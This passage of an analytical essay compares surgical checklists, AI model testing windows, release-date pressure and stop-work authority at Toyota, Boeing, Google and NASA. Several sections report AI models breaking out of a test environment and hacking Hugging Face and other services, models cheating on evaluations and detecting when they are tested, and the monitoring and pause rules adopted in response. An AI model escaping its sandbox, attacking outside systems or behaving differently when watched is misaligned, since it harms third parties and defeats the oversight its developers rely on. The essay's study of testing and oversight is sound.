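These observations support the idea that a checklist needs local backing, but not the stronger claim that hospitals cannot improve without local backing. National policy had promoted most of the recommended practices since 2007, through targets and inspections that many staff found harsh. By the time of the study, staff in all 19 units knew the practices and widely used them, even where the programme's safety team existed in name only. Years of outside pressure had probably achieved much of what the programme was supposed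 to do. The study also had weaknesses. Dixon-Woods and colleagues visited each unit for a limited period and did not systematically audit its practices, and one of them had been the programme's senior clinical lead.

### Which explanations fit the different results

Low statistical power, meaning too few patients to detect a real effect, does not explain the Ontario result well. An earlier analysis pooling three before-and-after studies found that surgical checklists reduced the risk of death by 43%. In Ontario, the 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. Odds and risk are almost the same for an event this rare, so the data are hard to reconcile with a reduction near 43%, though they are compatible with a smaller one. A 20% reduction from Ontario's starting level would prevent about 1.4 deaths per 1,000 operations, which would easily justify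 a few minutes of checking.

Ontario's patients were also at lower risk to begin with, because about 61% of the procedures did not involve a hospital stay. This explains less of the result than one might expect, because the risk of death did not change significantly among patients who did stay in hospital either. Their risk was 1.71% before the checklist and 1.58% after, and the starting level was slightly higher than in the WHO study.

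The two studies conflict less on deaths than their headline results suggest. In the four WHO hospitals in high-income countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, but this change, like the one in Ontario, was not statistically significant. The studies differ much more on complications, which fell from 10.3% to 7.1% in those four hospitals and hardly changed in Ontario. Part of this difference may come from measurement, since trained people looked for complications in the study by Haynes and colleagues, while Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative records, which can miss them.

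The choice of hospitals may explain the difference better than weak study design, which can't explain it alone because both teams compared outcomes before and after hospitals adopted a checklist. The WHO study included eight pilot sites with committed leaders, while the Ontario study included almost every hospital that performed surgery. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting a checklist and three had significantly more. Among 101 hospitals, about five significant changes would be expected by chance alone. If one of the six had published its own figures, they would have looked like another success for the checklist.

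The checklist's supporters tend to prefer the explanation that it was used poorly. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote an editorial on the Ontario study, and The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports his doubts about the hospitals' near-perfect compliance figures. Results from one Dutch hospital give good reason to share those doubts. The checklist was mandatory there, but staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations. Patients with a complete checklist had 77% lower odds of dying than patients before its introduction, while those with a partly completed one did no better than before. But staff may skip items when a patient is in immediate danger, so some of the patients with incomplete checklists were probably more likely to die anyway. Urbach and colleagues make a similar point about selection.

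Lack of training is equally hard to isolate. Apart from the WHO study, the studies with large effects either combined a checklist with extensive team training or used a much broader set of checklists. Most Ontario hospitals offered some education, but nobody measured how good it was or how much time staff had for it. Hospitals that invest heavily in training may also differ in other ways, such as having managers who care more about safety.

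The data therefore rule out a very large average benefit in Ontario, and they show that much of England's improvement would probably have happened without the programme. They can't show whether Ontario's result came from poor use, poor preparation or a checklist that does less than the early studies suggested. When Urbach and colleagues published their results, no randomised trial had shown that a surgical checklist works.

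### What carries over to software releases

The most useful lesson for AI companies is probably that completion rates are poor evidence that a review works. Ontario's hospitals reported almost perfect use of the checklist with little measurable benefit, and many English units filled it in after the procedure it was meant to guide. A company that reports a completed review for every release has shown only that people completed the reviews. It would learn more by recording which findings changed a product and having someone outside the product team collect that information, as in Michigan, where infection-control staff independent of the intensive care units reported the infections.

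Senior managers can sometimes remove an obstacle easily, as they did in Michigan by having chlorhexidine stocked. For developers, the equivalent might be giving testers access to the system as customers will experience it. The transformed English unit also suggests that people believe a junior colleague has the right to interrupt when they see senior colleagues accept being interrupted.

The authority to stop is much harder to transfer. A nurse who sees a doctor without a gown is almost certainly right that something is wrong, and the doctor can put one on in a minute. A tester who sees a chatbot give a few troubling answers may be unsure what they mean, and stopping may delay the release by weeks. Even Michigan's rule made an exception for emergencies, when delay could harm the patient, and product teams could easily come to describe every competitive launch as an emergency.

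Surgical checklists also contain steps that experts already know are effective. Surgeons have performed the same operations many times, and most of the relevant complications appear within days or weeks. A new AI model may cause harms that nobody has thought to put on a list. Some harms appear only after months of use, or in products that other companies build on the model, and there is often no agreed way to count them. OpenAI, for instance, had no specific test for flattery when it released its GPT-4o update.

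Small numbers make evaluation even harder. Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 procedures. If an AI company made 20 major releases a year and a new review reduced the number causing serious harm from four to two, the company could not distinguish the improvement from luck for several years. It could still use England's staged design by introducing the review in some product teams before others, preferably in random order, and comparing how many problems each group found and repaired before launch.

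The greatest practical difference may be how long it takes to fix a problem once it is found. When a surgical team discovers just before the incision that a patient has not had antibiotics, it can usually give them with only a short delay. A new kind of failure in an AI model may take days or weeks to measure and repair, and a checklist cannot add that time to the release schedule.

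## Testing time and release dates

AI companies rarely publish how long they test a model before release. Most of what outsiders know about this comes from journalists, who rely heavily on anonymous testers.

### How long testers get

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days with o3, a more powerful model then about to be released (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester who thought the company should be getting more cautious, not less. Someone who knew about the GPT-4 tests said the tests had revealed dangerous capabilities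 two months in (Windows Central, *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*). A team with only a few days would probably have missed those capabilities, unless its tests were much faster.

OpenAI replied that its tests had become faster because it had automated some of them. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

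Automation doesn't resolve all the complaints in the report. Testers can measure how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon by first *fine-tuning* it, or giving it extra training on relevant material. OpenAI had promised such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models, according to the Financial Times. A former employee also criticised the company for testing *checkpoints*, intermediate versions of a model still in development. OpenAI said that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that it documented its methods openly.

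OpenAI had already had trouble with a release schedule in 2024, when its leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o and testers squeezed the evaluations required by the company's safety framework into one week. In a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal, three people said members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. A representative of the testing team said one week was enough to complete the tests but conceded that it was "not the best way to do it". OpenAI denied cutting corners and promised more time in future, less than a year before the Financial Times story appeared.

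That week was only part of the testing, however. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* says that more than 100 outside testers had access to various versions of the model between early March and late June. The length of a testing window therefore depends on which tests and versions one counts. GPT-4's six months and o3's few days may not be directly comparable, so the real decline could be smaller than those figures suggest.

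By July 2026, some outside testers were also reporting that they had far less time before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to the Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its limit on requests, so they couldn't run large evaluations before the launch. Axios did not say how many testers reported this or which companies were responsible.

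Outside testers can't easily insist on better terms, because companies give them access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side", Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, told Axios. A tester who complains about a short testing period may not get access next time.

A company can also create time pressure with its own safety rules. Anthropic's first framework required a round of evaluations every three months. In 2024, it finished one round three days late because its teams wanted to improve their *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do. Poor elicitation is dangerous because it makes a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic (2026) lists the delay among its lapses and says it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The longer interval gives testers more time, but a model can change a good deal in six months.

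### How much a longer window helps

Suppose that a model has a serious flaw that testers would need 60 days to find on average. Suppose also that they find it at a constant rate, so that if they haven't found it yet, their chance of finding it tomorrow is always the same. The chance that they find it within t days is then:

chance of finding the flaw = 1 − e^(−t/60)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The table below gives results for several testing windows, with two variations in which the testers work faster or slower.

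| Testing window | Average of 60 days to find the flaw | Three times as fast (20 days) | A quarter as fast (240 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 11% | 30% | 3% |
| 14 days | 21% | 50% | 6% |
| 30 days | 39% | 78% | 12% |
| 90 days | 78% | 99% | 31% |
| 180 days | 95% | over 99% | 53% |

Even six months may be too short if a model has many such flaws. With ten of them, each equally hard to find and independent of the others, testers would find all ten within 180 days only about 60% of the time.

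The 60-day average is a made-up figure loosely based on the story about GPT-4. A single discovery after two months is very little evidence of the true average. Under the same assumptions, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 16 days to more than six years. People are also more likely to tell a journalist about a discovery that took two months than one that took an afternoon.

A constant rate is also a simplification. Testers may spend their first days setting up software and learning how the model behaves, which would make a short window even worse than the table shows. Or they may run their most promising tests first, so the first week would be more useful than any later one. The formula also assumes the flaw is present from the first day, but further training can introduce a new one just before launch.

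Still, the formula helps to evaluate OpenAI's reply about automation. The result depends only on the testers' speed multiplied by their time, so a team that works three times as fast achieves as much in 10 days as it used to in 30. Testers would have to find flaws about 26 times as fast to achieve in 7 days what once took 180. That may be realistic for flaws that a computer can look for by sending a model thousands of standard questions, but it is much less plausible for flaws that nobody has thought to write a question about.

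Suppose that automation makes testers 26 times as fast at finding half of the flaws but no faster at finding the other half. In a week, they would find about 95% of the first half and 11% of the second, or 53% overall. The company could truthfully say that its automated tests were as good as ever, even though its testers now missed about 47% of the flaws instead of 5%.

Limits on access slow testers down. If a shared connection allows testers only a quarter of the requests they need, and their speed falls in proportion, they have a 3% chance of finding the flaw in a week. A lack of money can also slow them down. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one cybersecurity test would require previously unknown software vulnerabilities, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

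More testing time may hardly help with some flaws. Chan warned that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn to recognise when someone is testing them. If a model misbehaves only when it detects no sign of testing, an ordinary test may never reveal the problem.

Other questions take longer to answer than any likely release schedule allows. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to test how much its models could help with dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, and Anthropic (2026) says that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Given this uncertainty, the company applied stricter safeguards before it had proof that they were necessary. This is a sensible alternative to waiting if the safeguards work and the company can afford them.

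### Why a release date needs slack

Testers also have to find a flaw early enough for someone to repair it. Suppose the imaginary company with the chatbot needs 10 days to test a new model, 15 to fix a serious flaw and 5 to retest the repaired version. If it has scheduled the release for day 14, a serious flaw found on day 10 would delay the release to day 30, 16 days late.

The schedule has too little *slack*, the spare time between the end of testing and the release. The company has 4 days of slack, but the repair and the retest take 20. Even if a tester found the flaw on the first day, the repaired model would not be ready until day 21, a week late. On this schedule, every serious finding delays the release, so reporting one amounts to asking the company to miss its date.

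Delaying a release adds to D, the loss from stopping, and a stop is worthwhile only if p × H is greater than D, where p is the chance that the objection is right and H is the loss from a harmful release. Suppose that H is 100, each day of delay adds 1 to D, and breaking a publicly announced date adds another 20. If nobody outside the company knows the date, D is 16 for a 16-day delay, and the company should stop for any objection with more than a 16% chance of being right. If the company has announced the date, D is 36 and the threshold rises to 36%. If a tester is 25% sure of her finding, the company should stop in the first case but not in the second, although the flaw and the evidence are the same.

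The company also loses more by testing further to find out whether she is right once it has announced a date. Three more days of testing would lose it 3 units before the announcement and 23 after it. The numbers are invented, but the pattern probably holds for real companies, since much of the embarrassment comes from missing a date at all.

One solution is to let the release date depend on the test results. The imaginary company could release on day 10 if the tests find no serious flaw and on day 30 if they do. If one model in five has a serious flaw, the average release date is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30, or day 14, so the company would be no slower on average than if it released every model on day 14 regardless of the results. It would need to tolerate some uncertainty, and a failed retest would add another 20 days, but it could avoid most of the embarrassment of a delay by announcing a date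 only after the tests.

In April 2024, GPT-4o's testing team saw that it would be short of time, and its representative agreed on a fallback plan with OpenAI's leaders. If the evaluations produced alarming results, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This was a good idea because the company could then have kept its launch date by releasing a somewhat weaker product. The company also delayed some audio and video features to continue safety work on them.

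The team also prepared by holding practice runs a few weeks ahead and booking human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready. But it had to warn the advisory group that reviewed the results that there would be little time to analyse them.

### What makes a date hard to move

A company creates some of the pressure to release on schedule itself when it announces a launch or plans a launch party. A partner that has built a product around the new model can add to the pressure, since it may have engineers waiting and its own launch date. There seems to be little public evidence on how often companies have released a flawed model on schedule because of such commitments.

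Testers mention rivals more often. The people who spoke to the Financial Times believed that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. A competitor can also make particular release dates important, because a company that launches a week after a rival's similar model may miss the attention and customers it might have won by launching a week before it.

Investors also have an interest in the schedule, especially at companies preparing to go public, but they don't always push for speed. Some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive to talk less about the dangers of AI, while another considered the warnings credible, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

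### When rivals affect the safety rules

Competition can affect a company's safety rules as well as its release dates. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework stating that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (quoted in Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The framework requires OpenAI to first confirm that the level of risk has really changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

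The critic Gary Marcus took the clause as a sign that none of OpenAI's safety promises were firm, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, saw an accelerating race to the bottom. Other experts praised the new framework's clearer risk categories and welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish it at all.

The clause is narrower than some of this criticism implies, because it applies only after a rival has released a risky system. OpenAI could not use it to justify rushing out a model merely because it expected such a release. But the clause makes OpenAI's requirements depend partly on its least careful competitor. If several companies adopted similar clauses, one reckless release could allow all the others to lower their standards.

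Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The company argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

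Anthropic had other reasons besides competition. It had struggled to tell whether a model had passed a danger threshold, and governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Some of the safeguards it might need for future models also looked impossible for one company to build alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving *highly capable* models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

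A close race between companies with uneven safety measures fits neither description, and the pressure to keep a release date is likely to be greatest in such a race. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it chose, but employees who want a delay can no longer point to a rule that requires one. They have to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer that the risks outweigh the benefits. The new policy does make it harder to use competitors as an excuse. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what they are doing, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both explicitly approve the risk report.

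Anthropic's argument is much stronger for some harms than for others. If criminals could use a new model to break into hospitals' computers, and a rival will release an equally capable and less protected model next month, stopping the first release prevents only about a month of harm, so H is much smaller than it seems. The argument fails for the chatbot that congratulates people on stopping their medicine. If the imaginary company delays it, most of its users will keep using the older, safer version, whatever its rivals release. A company that invokes competition should therefore have to explain why the harm would happen anyway.

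### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

OpenAI showed in 2026 that a leading company can slow down while competing with others. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July some of the company's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then paused *reinforcement learning*, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. That pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company also delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

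OpenAI wrote that the slowdown came with "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that the new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The slowdown was limited, since smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued.

It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have slowed down without the break-in. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, Yang (杨) reports for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said no single event had been decisive and pointed to a series of research findings. Models were improving faster than researchers had expected, and several results showed varying degrees of misalignment.

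OpenAI also had a separate reason to act. On 7 August, it determined that Astra, which had played no part in the break-in, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Some slowdown would therefore probably have happened even without the break-in.

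The dates suggest that the Hugging Face incident still mattered a great deal. OpenAI announced the two-week training pause on 18 August, so the pause must have begun by about 4 August, a few days before the company reached its conclusion about Astra. Staff may already have suspected how capable Astra was, but in September OpenAI said the pause followed the incident and was used to harden its training systems. Most plausibly, the break-in largely determined when the pause began and how much training it covered, while Astra's test results would have forced a narrower slowdown on their own.

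This matters for testers because most of their findings don't involve a public scandal. A company that delays work after its models have hacked someone else's systems may not delay it over a worrying pattern in test results. OpenAI's decision in September to scrap the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of how a company responds to such findings, since it followed internal tests.

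The August slowdown was also easier than postponing an announced launch, because the timing of Astra's release was unclear and OpenAI had no public date to miss. Even so, OpenAI accepted real delays while its main rival carried on, which weakens the claim that competition makes slowing down impossible.

One company's restraint may still achieve little if others don't follow. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that keeping humans in charge "will take more than a unilateral temporary pause". OpenAI has since asked for help with this problem in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), which calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. If the leading companies agreed on such standards and could check each other's compliance, a delay would put each at less of a disadvantage.

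### Testing during training

The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test of unreleased OpenAI models, so even a perfect check before the public launch would have come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a clever misaligned model could already do damage during training or internal tests. He and some other evaluators want outside testing to begin while a model is still in training.

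Giving testers early versions of a model would also give them more time. Suppose they get early versions 30 days before the final one, and a day with an early version is worth half a day with the final one because the model keeps changing. If they then have 7 days with the final version, their total access is worth 22 days with it. Their chance of finding a flaw that takes 60 days on average to find rises from 11% to about 31%. Engineers would also learn about some flaws while they could still change the training.

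Early testing can't fully replace a final check, because testers who see only checkpoints may miss a flaw that appears in the last stage of training. OpenAI claimed that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, which would reduce this risk, but an important ability could still have differed. Companies should therefore test early and leave time to repeat the most important tests on the version they intend to release.

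OpenAI now monitors reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for all of its most capable models. Yang reports that before July, OpenAI had monitoring tools that could have detected what the models were trying to do, but it had not applied them to the test because it had underestimated the system. Researchers took about a week to discover the break-in. OpenAI now aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. After the most serious kind of alert, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity.

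Under this rule, work stops if staff run out of time to investigate an alert, whereas a product with a fixed launch date goes out even if testers run out of time. Companies can't simply copy the rule for releases, because pausing a training run for an hour is much cheaper than postponing a launch. They could still decide in advance that certain kinds of unresolved finding will delay a release.

Anthropic has tried separating part of its safety review from its release schedule. It now publishes a report on the risks of all its models every three to six months and asks any outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. No launch has to wait for this review, so reviewers should face less pressure to finish quickly. But a new model can come out between reports. If it is significantly more capable than the earlier ones, Anthropic has to publish a discussion of how it changes the risks, but the full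 outside review may come months after the release.

### Government access before release

A government can also ask for time. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which called for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The period ends when the first partners receive the model, which may be some time before the public does.

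A rejected draft from May would have allowed 90 days for testing, while some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If a flaw takes 60 days to find on average, testers would have a 21% chance of finding it within 14 days, 39% within 30 and 78% within 90.

The order covers only models with advanced cybersecurity capabilities, so government testers would probably not look for a chatbot's bad medical advice. But the waiting period could give a company's own staff time to work on other problems. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their schedules should allow for the wait. If a company has to wait 30 days anyway, the imaginary team has exactly enough time for its 10 days of testing, 15 of repairs and 5 of retesting,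 provided that repairing the model doesn't restart the 30 days. Outsiders can't easily check whether it does, because the administration decided not to publish the framework, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports.

Evaluators need enough staff as well as access to models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, already had agreements to evaluate some companies' models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A separate proposal would make such evaluations mandatory but let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to meet its deadlines. An understaffed agency would in effect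 approve any model it couldn't finish testing in time. The proposal reasonably protects companies from waiting indefinitely, but a limited extension for unfinished tests could do that too.

Although the June order rules out any mandatory licence, the government has already changed release plans. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, although it had planned to make the model generally available. News that the administration had cleared a broad launch came on 8 July, 12 days after the limited one. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without public rules, and that a president could use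 them to favour friendly companies. The advocacy group is a firm critic of the administration, but its concern about secrecy is reasonable, because outsiders who can't see why the government delayed a model can't tell whether testers used the extra days to look for flaws.

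## The power to stop work in other industries

Extra testing time prevents harm only if someone can act on what the testers find. Other industries have assigned that power in different ways. At Toyota, any assembly worker can call for a stop. At Boeing, selected employees sign off on aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator. Some software teams freeze new releases once a service has failed for longer than an agreed time. At NASA, managers decided in meetings whether a space shuttle was fit to launch.

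| | Who may stop | What happens next | Who may restart | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota's assembly line | Any worker | A team leader comes at once, and the line stops if the problem outlasts the work cycle | The team leader | The plant, usually for seconds or minutes |
| Boeing's delegated staff | An employee authorised to sign for the regulator | The aircraft waits | The same employee, or a colleague whom managers ask instead | Boeing through late deliveries, and the employee through friction with managers |
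| Google's error budget | The team, under a rule it has already accepted | Most releases stop while engineers work on reliability | Nobody has to decide, because releases resume when the service meets its target again | The product team, whose new features wait |
| Shuttle launch review | Managers at NASA and its contractors | They debate the evidence | The same managers | NASA's schedule, and the contractor's standing with its customer |

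### Any worker may stop

In Toyota's *andon* system, a worker who finds a defect or needs help pulls a cord or presses a button, which sounds an alarm and turns on a light. The line keeps moving until the end of the current work cycle, which gives the team leader about 5 to 30 seconds to respond, and stops there only if the problem remains (Lean Blog, 2026, drawing on Liker and Meier's *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*). Most problems are resolved in that time, and if one segment does stop, buffers between segments keep the rest of the plant running (Lean Blog, 2024).

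The line stops if the team leader comes late or can't decide, so the worker doesn't have to persuade anyone. OpenAI's rule for its most serious monitoring alerts has the same default.

Workers at Toyota's Kentucky plant pull the cord about 5,000 times a day while building 2,000 vehicles, according to the training company Gemba Academy. People usually quote Lean Blog (2007) as reporting 2,000 pulls a week at Toyota and two at Ford. The two Toyota figures differ by more than a factor of ten, so neither is very reliable, but both suggest that workers there pull the cord all the time.

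Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) offers a reason why other factories struggle to copy Toyota's practice of letting workers stop the line. A worker who pulls the cord is immediately identified with the stoppage, while the consequences of a missed defect fall on someone else later. Toyota makes workers less reluctant to pull the cord when supervisors arrive without looking irritated and teams treat a false alarm as a good catch. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from people who promote Toyota's methods.

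Oil, gas and construction companies often promise their workers *stop work authority*, meaning that anyone may halt a job that looks unsafe. Some workers are also asked to sign a pledge to use it, which can make them easier to blame for an accident if they kept working.

In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) used focus groups to find out what makes it hard for workers to stop work. Some workers feared how others would react, disagreed about the risk or doubted that anyone would believe them. Job security mattered too. A formal policy helped somewhat, since workers could cite it as their reason for stopping, but they also needed support from managers and their team.

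*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) is based on three months of observing ordinary work at a water utility, including ride-alongs with six repair crews. The study used observation rather than focus groups, which tend to bring out memorable conflicts. It found that stopping was routine. Operators who worked alone handed at least part of almost half their jobs to others, usually because a crew with more people or better tools could do the work more easily. They didn't have to justify this, and they didn't think of it as a safety decision.

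Havinga and colleagues saw the utility's checklists stop work only once, when an operator realised that a job lay inside a rail corridor and asked for a rail observer. All but one of the crews said some checklist items were impossible to meet. They ticked these items, crossed them or left them blank, then did the job anyway, because another crew would have faced the same conditions. Crews also tended to continue when a job was urgent and no replacement crew was available.

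The study covered only ten operators on these crews, at a company where people already listened to them. Still, it suggests that workers stop more readily when there is another way to get the job done. OpenAI's plan to fall back on an earlier version of GPT-4o might likewise have made it easier to object.

### A named expert must sign

Before Boeing can deliver an aircraft in the United States, someone must certify that it is safe to fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees do this and other certification work on its behalf, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing had about 1,000 such employees in 2022, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*. On large aircraft projects, the FAA routinely delegates more than 90% of the certification work.

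These employees have formal authority to stop work, but they work for the company that wants their signature. In November 2016, while Boeing was certifying the 737 MAX, it surveyed more than 520 of them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that 39% of those who responded believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of that group had experienced it more than once. Their comments mentioned heavy workloads, the schedule and the confusion of having two roles.

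Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. When the committee asked about the survey, Boeing's chief executive emphasised that 97% of employees understood how to report undue pressure. Knowing how to report pressure is a poor measure of whether people can use their authority, for much the same reason that completion rates were a poor measure of Ontario's surgical checklists. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and were very critical of Boeing, but the figures are Boeing's own. The figures don't show that pressure on a particular employee caused either crash.

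Managers could weaken the arrangement without openly overriding anyone. The FAA alleged that employees in two ODA units reported to managers outside the approved structure between 2017 and 2019. The Tico Times reported that some inspectors complained of managers "shopping" for a cooperative colleague. That FAA survey questioned only 32 people, of whom 35%, or about 11, raised concerns about independence.

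In Boeing's surveys, the share of ODA members who reported interference fell from 40.1% in 2019 to 13.9% in 2022, and the share worried about retaliation fell from 37.1% to 24.1%. An outside firm ran the 2022 survey with different questions, so part of the drop may come from the change in method. Aviation Week also reported that the FAA had given every ODA member a named contact at the agency, which should make it easier to bypass a manager.

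Other evidence suggests the problem persisted. In a review published by the FAA in 2024, an expert panel reported that interviewees, including ODA members, doubted whether they could report safety concerns without retaliation. In a Boeing survey that May, only 47% of respondents agreed that schedule pressure did not cause their team to lower its standards (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024). The survey asked about teams at Boeing generally, not just ODA members. The FAA also found that a Boeing employee had pressed an ODA member to sign off on a non-compliant 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

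By 2024, FAA staff had received 34 allegations of undue pressure on ODA members and had closed 14 of them, after an average of 335 days. By the time a case closed, the aircraft in question would normally have been in service for months.

An ODA member could hold back one aircraft, but nobody on the factory floor could slow production. In 2018, work groups at the 737 plant asked about pausing production to catch up on half-finished aircraft. Managers replied that a pause was impossible because of its effects on suppliers, airlines and the share price, according to a Seattle Times report that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes.

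### A threshold agreed in advance

Software teams can avoid some of these arguments by agreeing on a stopping rule before they know which release it will affect. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that extreme reliability is expensive and slows new features, while users often can't tell the difference. Google's teams therefore set a reliability target below 100%, and the failure that this target permits is the *error budget*.

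Suppose the target is for a service to work 99.9% of the time over 30 days:

- 30 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes = 43,200 minutes
- 0.1% of 43,200 minutes = 43.2 minutes of permitted failure

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a rule for an online game that limits how long the service can fail in a four-week window. The limit would be 40.3 minutes. If the service exceeds it, the team halts all changes, including new features, except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent faults, until the service is back within its target. If people disagree about the calculation or what the rule requires, the chief technology officer decides.

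With a *rolling window*, the team always counts the minutes of failure in the most recent 30 days. If the service fails for 20 minutes on 1 June and for 30 minutes on 15 June, the total is 50 minutes and releases stop. On 1 July, the first failure drops out of the window, leaving 30 minutes, and releases can resume. Releases are frozen for about 16 days without anyone having to argue that a particular new feature is dangerous.

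The rule also protects the product team, which can take risks with new features as long as it has budget left. This may explain why developers would accept a limit that sometimes works against them. But if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the unreleased changes pile up, and Google Cloud (2018) warns that a series of broken releases is then almost inevitable.

It is unclear how often companies enforce such freezes. In *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering*, McCoy and Forsgren (2020) report that 46% of 572 surveyed professionals used reliability targets. Of these, 90% took some action after missing a target, but most chose internal measures, which can be much milder than a freeze. Google helped produce the survey and has an interest in spreading its own methods.

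Error budgets suit failures that are easy to count and quick to repair. They are less suitable for a new AI model, because it has used none of its budget before release. A developer could apply the same idea to test results, for example by allowing one harmful answer in 10,000. In a test with 50,000 questions about medicines, a sixth harmful answer would then block the release. This works only for harms that someone thought to test for, and the developer would need a much stricter rule for a harm it could not undo.

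### A meeting decides

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would keep the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints from sealing properly. They recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the O-ring temperature at the coldest previous launch, and the forecast for the morning was far colder.

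NASA's booster managers challenged the recommendation not to launch, and Thiokol asked for a break in the conference call. During the break, a senior executive told the company's vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections. The next morning a joint failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

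William Rogers led the presidential commission that investigated the accident. It concluded in 1986 that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that contractors normally had to show a launch was safe, but that evening his side had to prove it was unsafe. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the objection.

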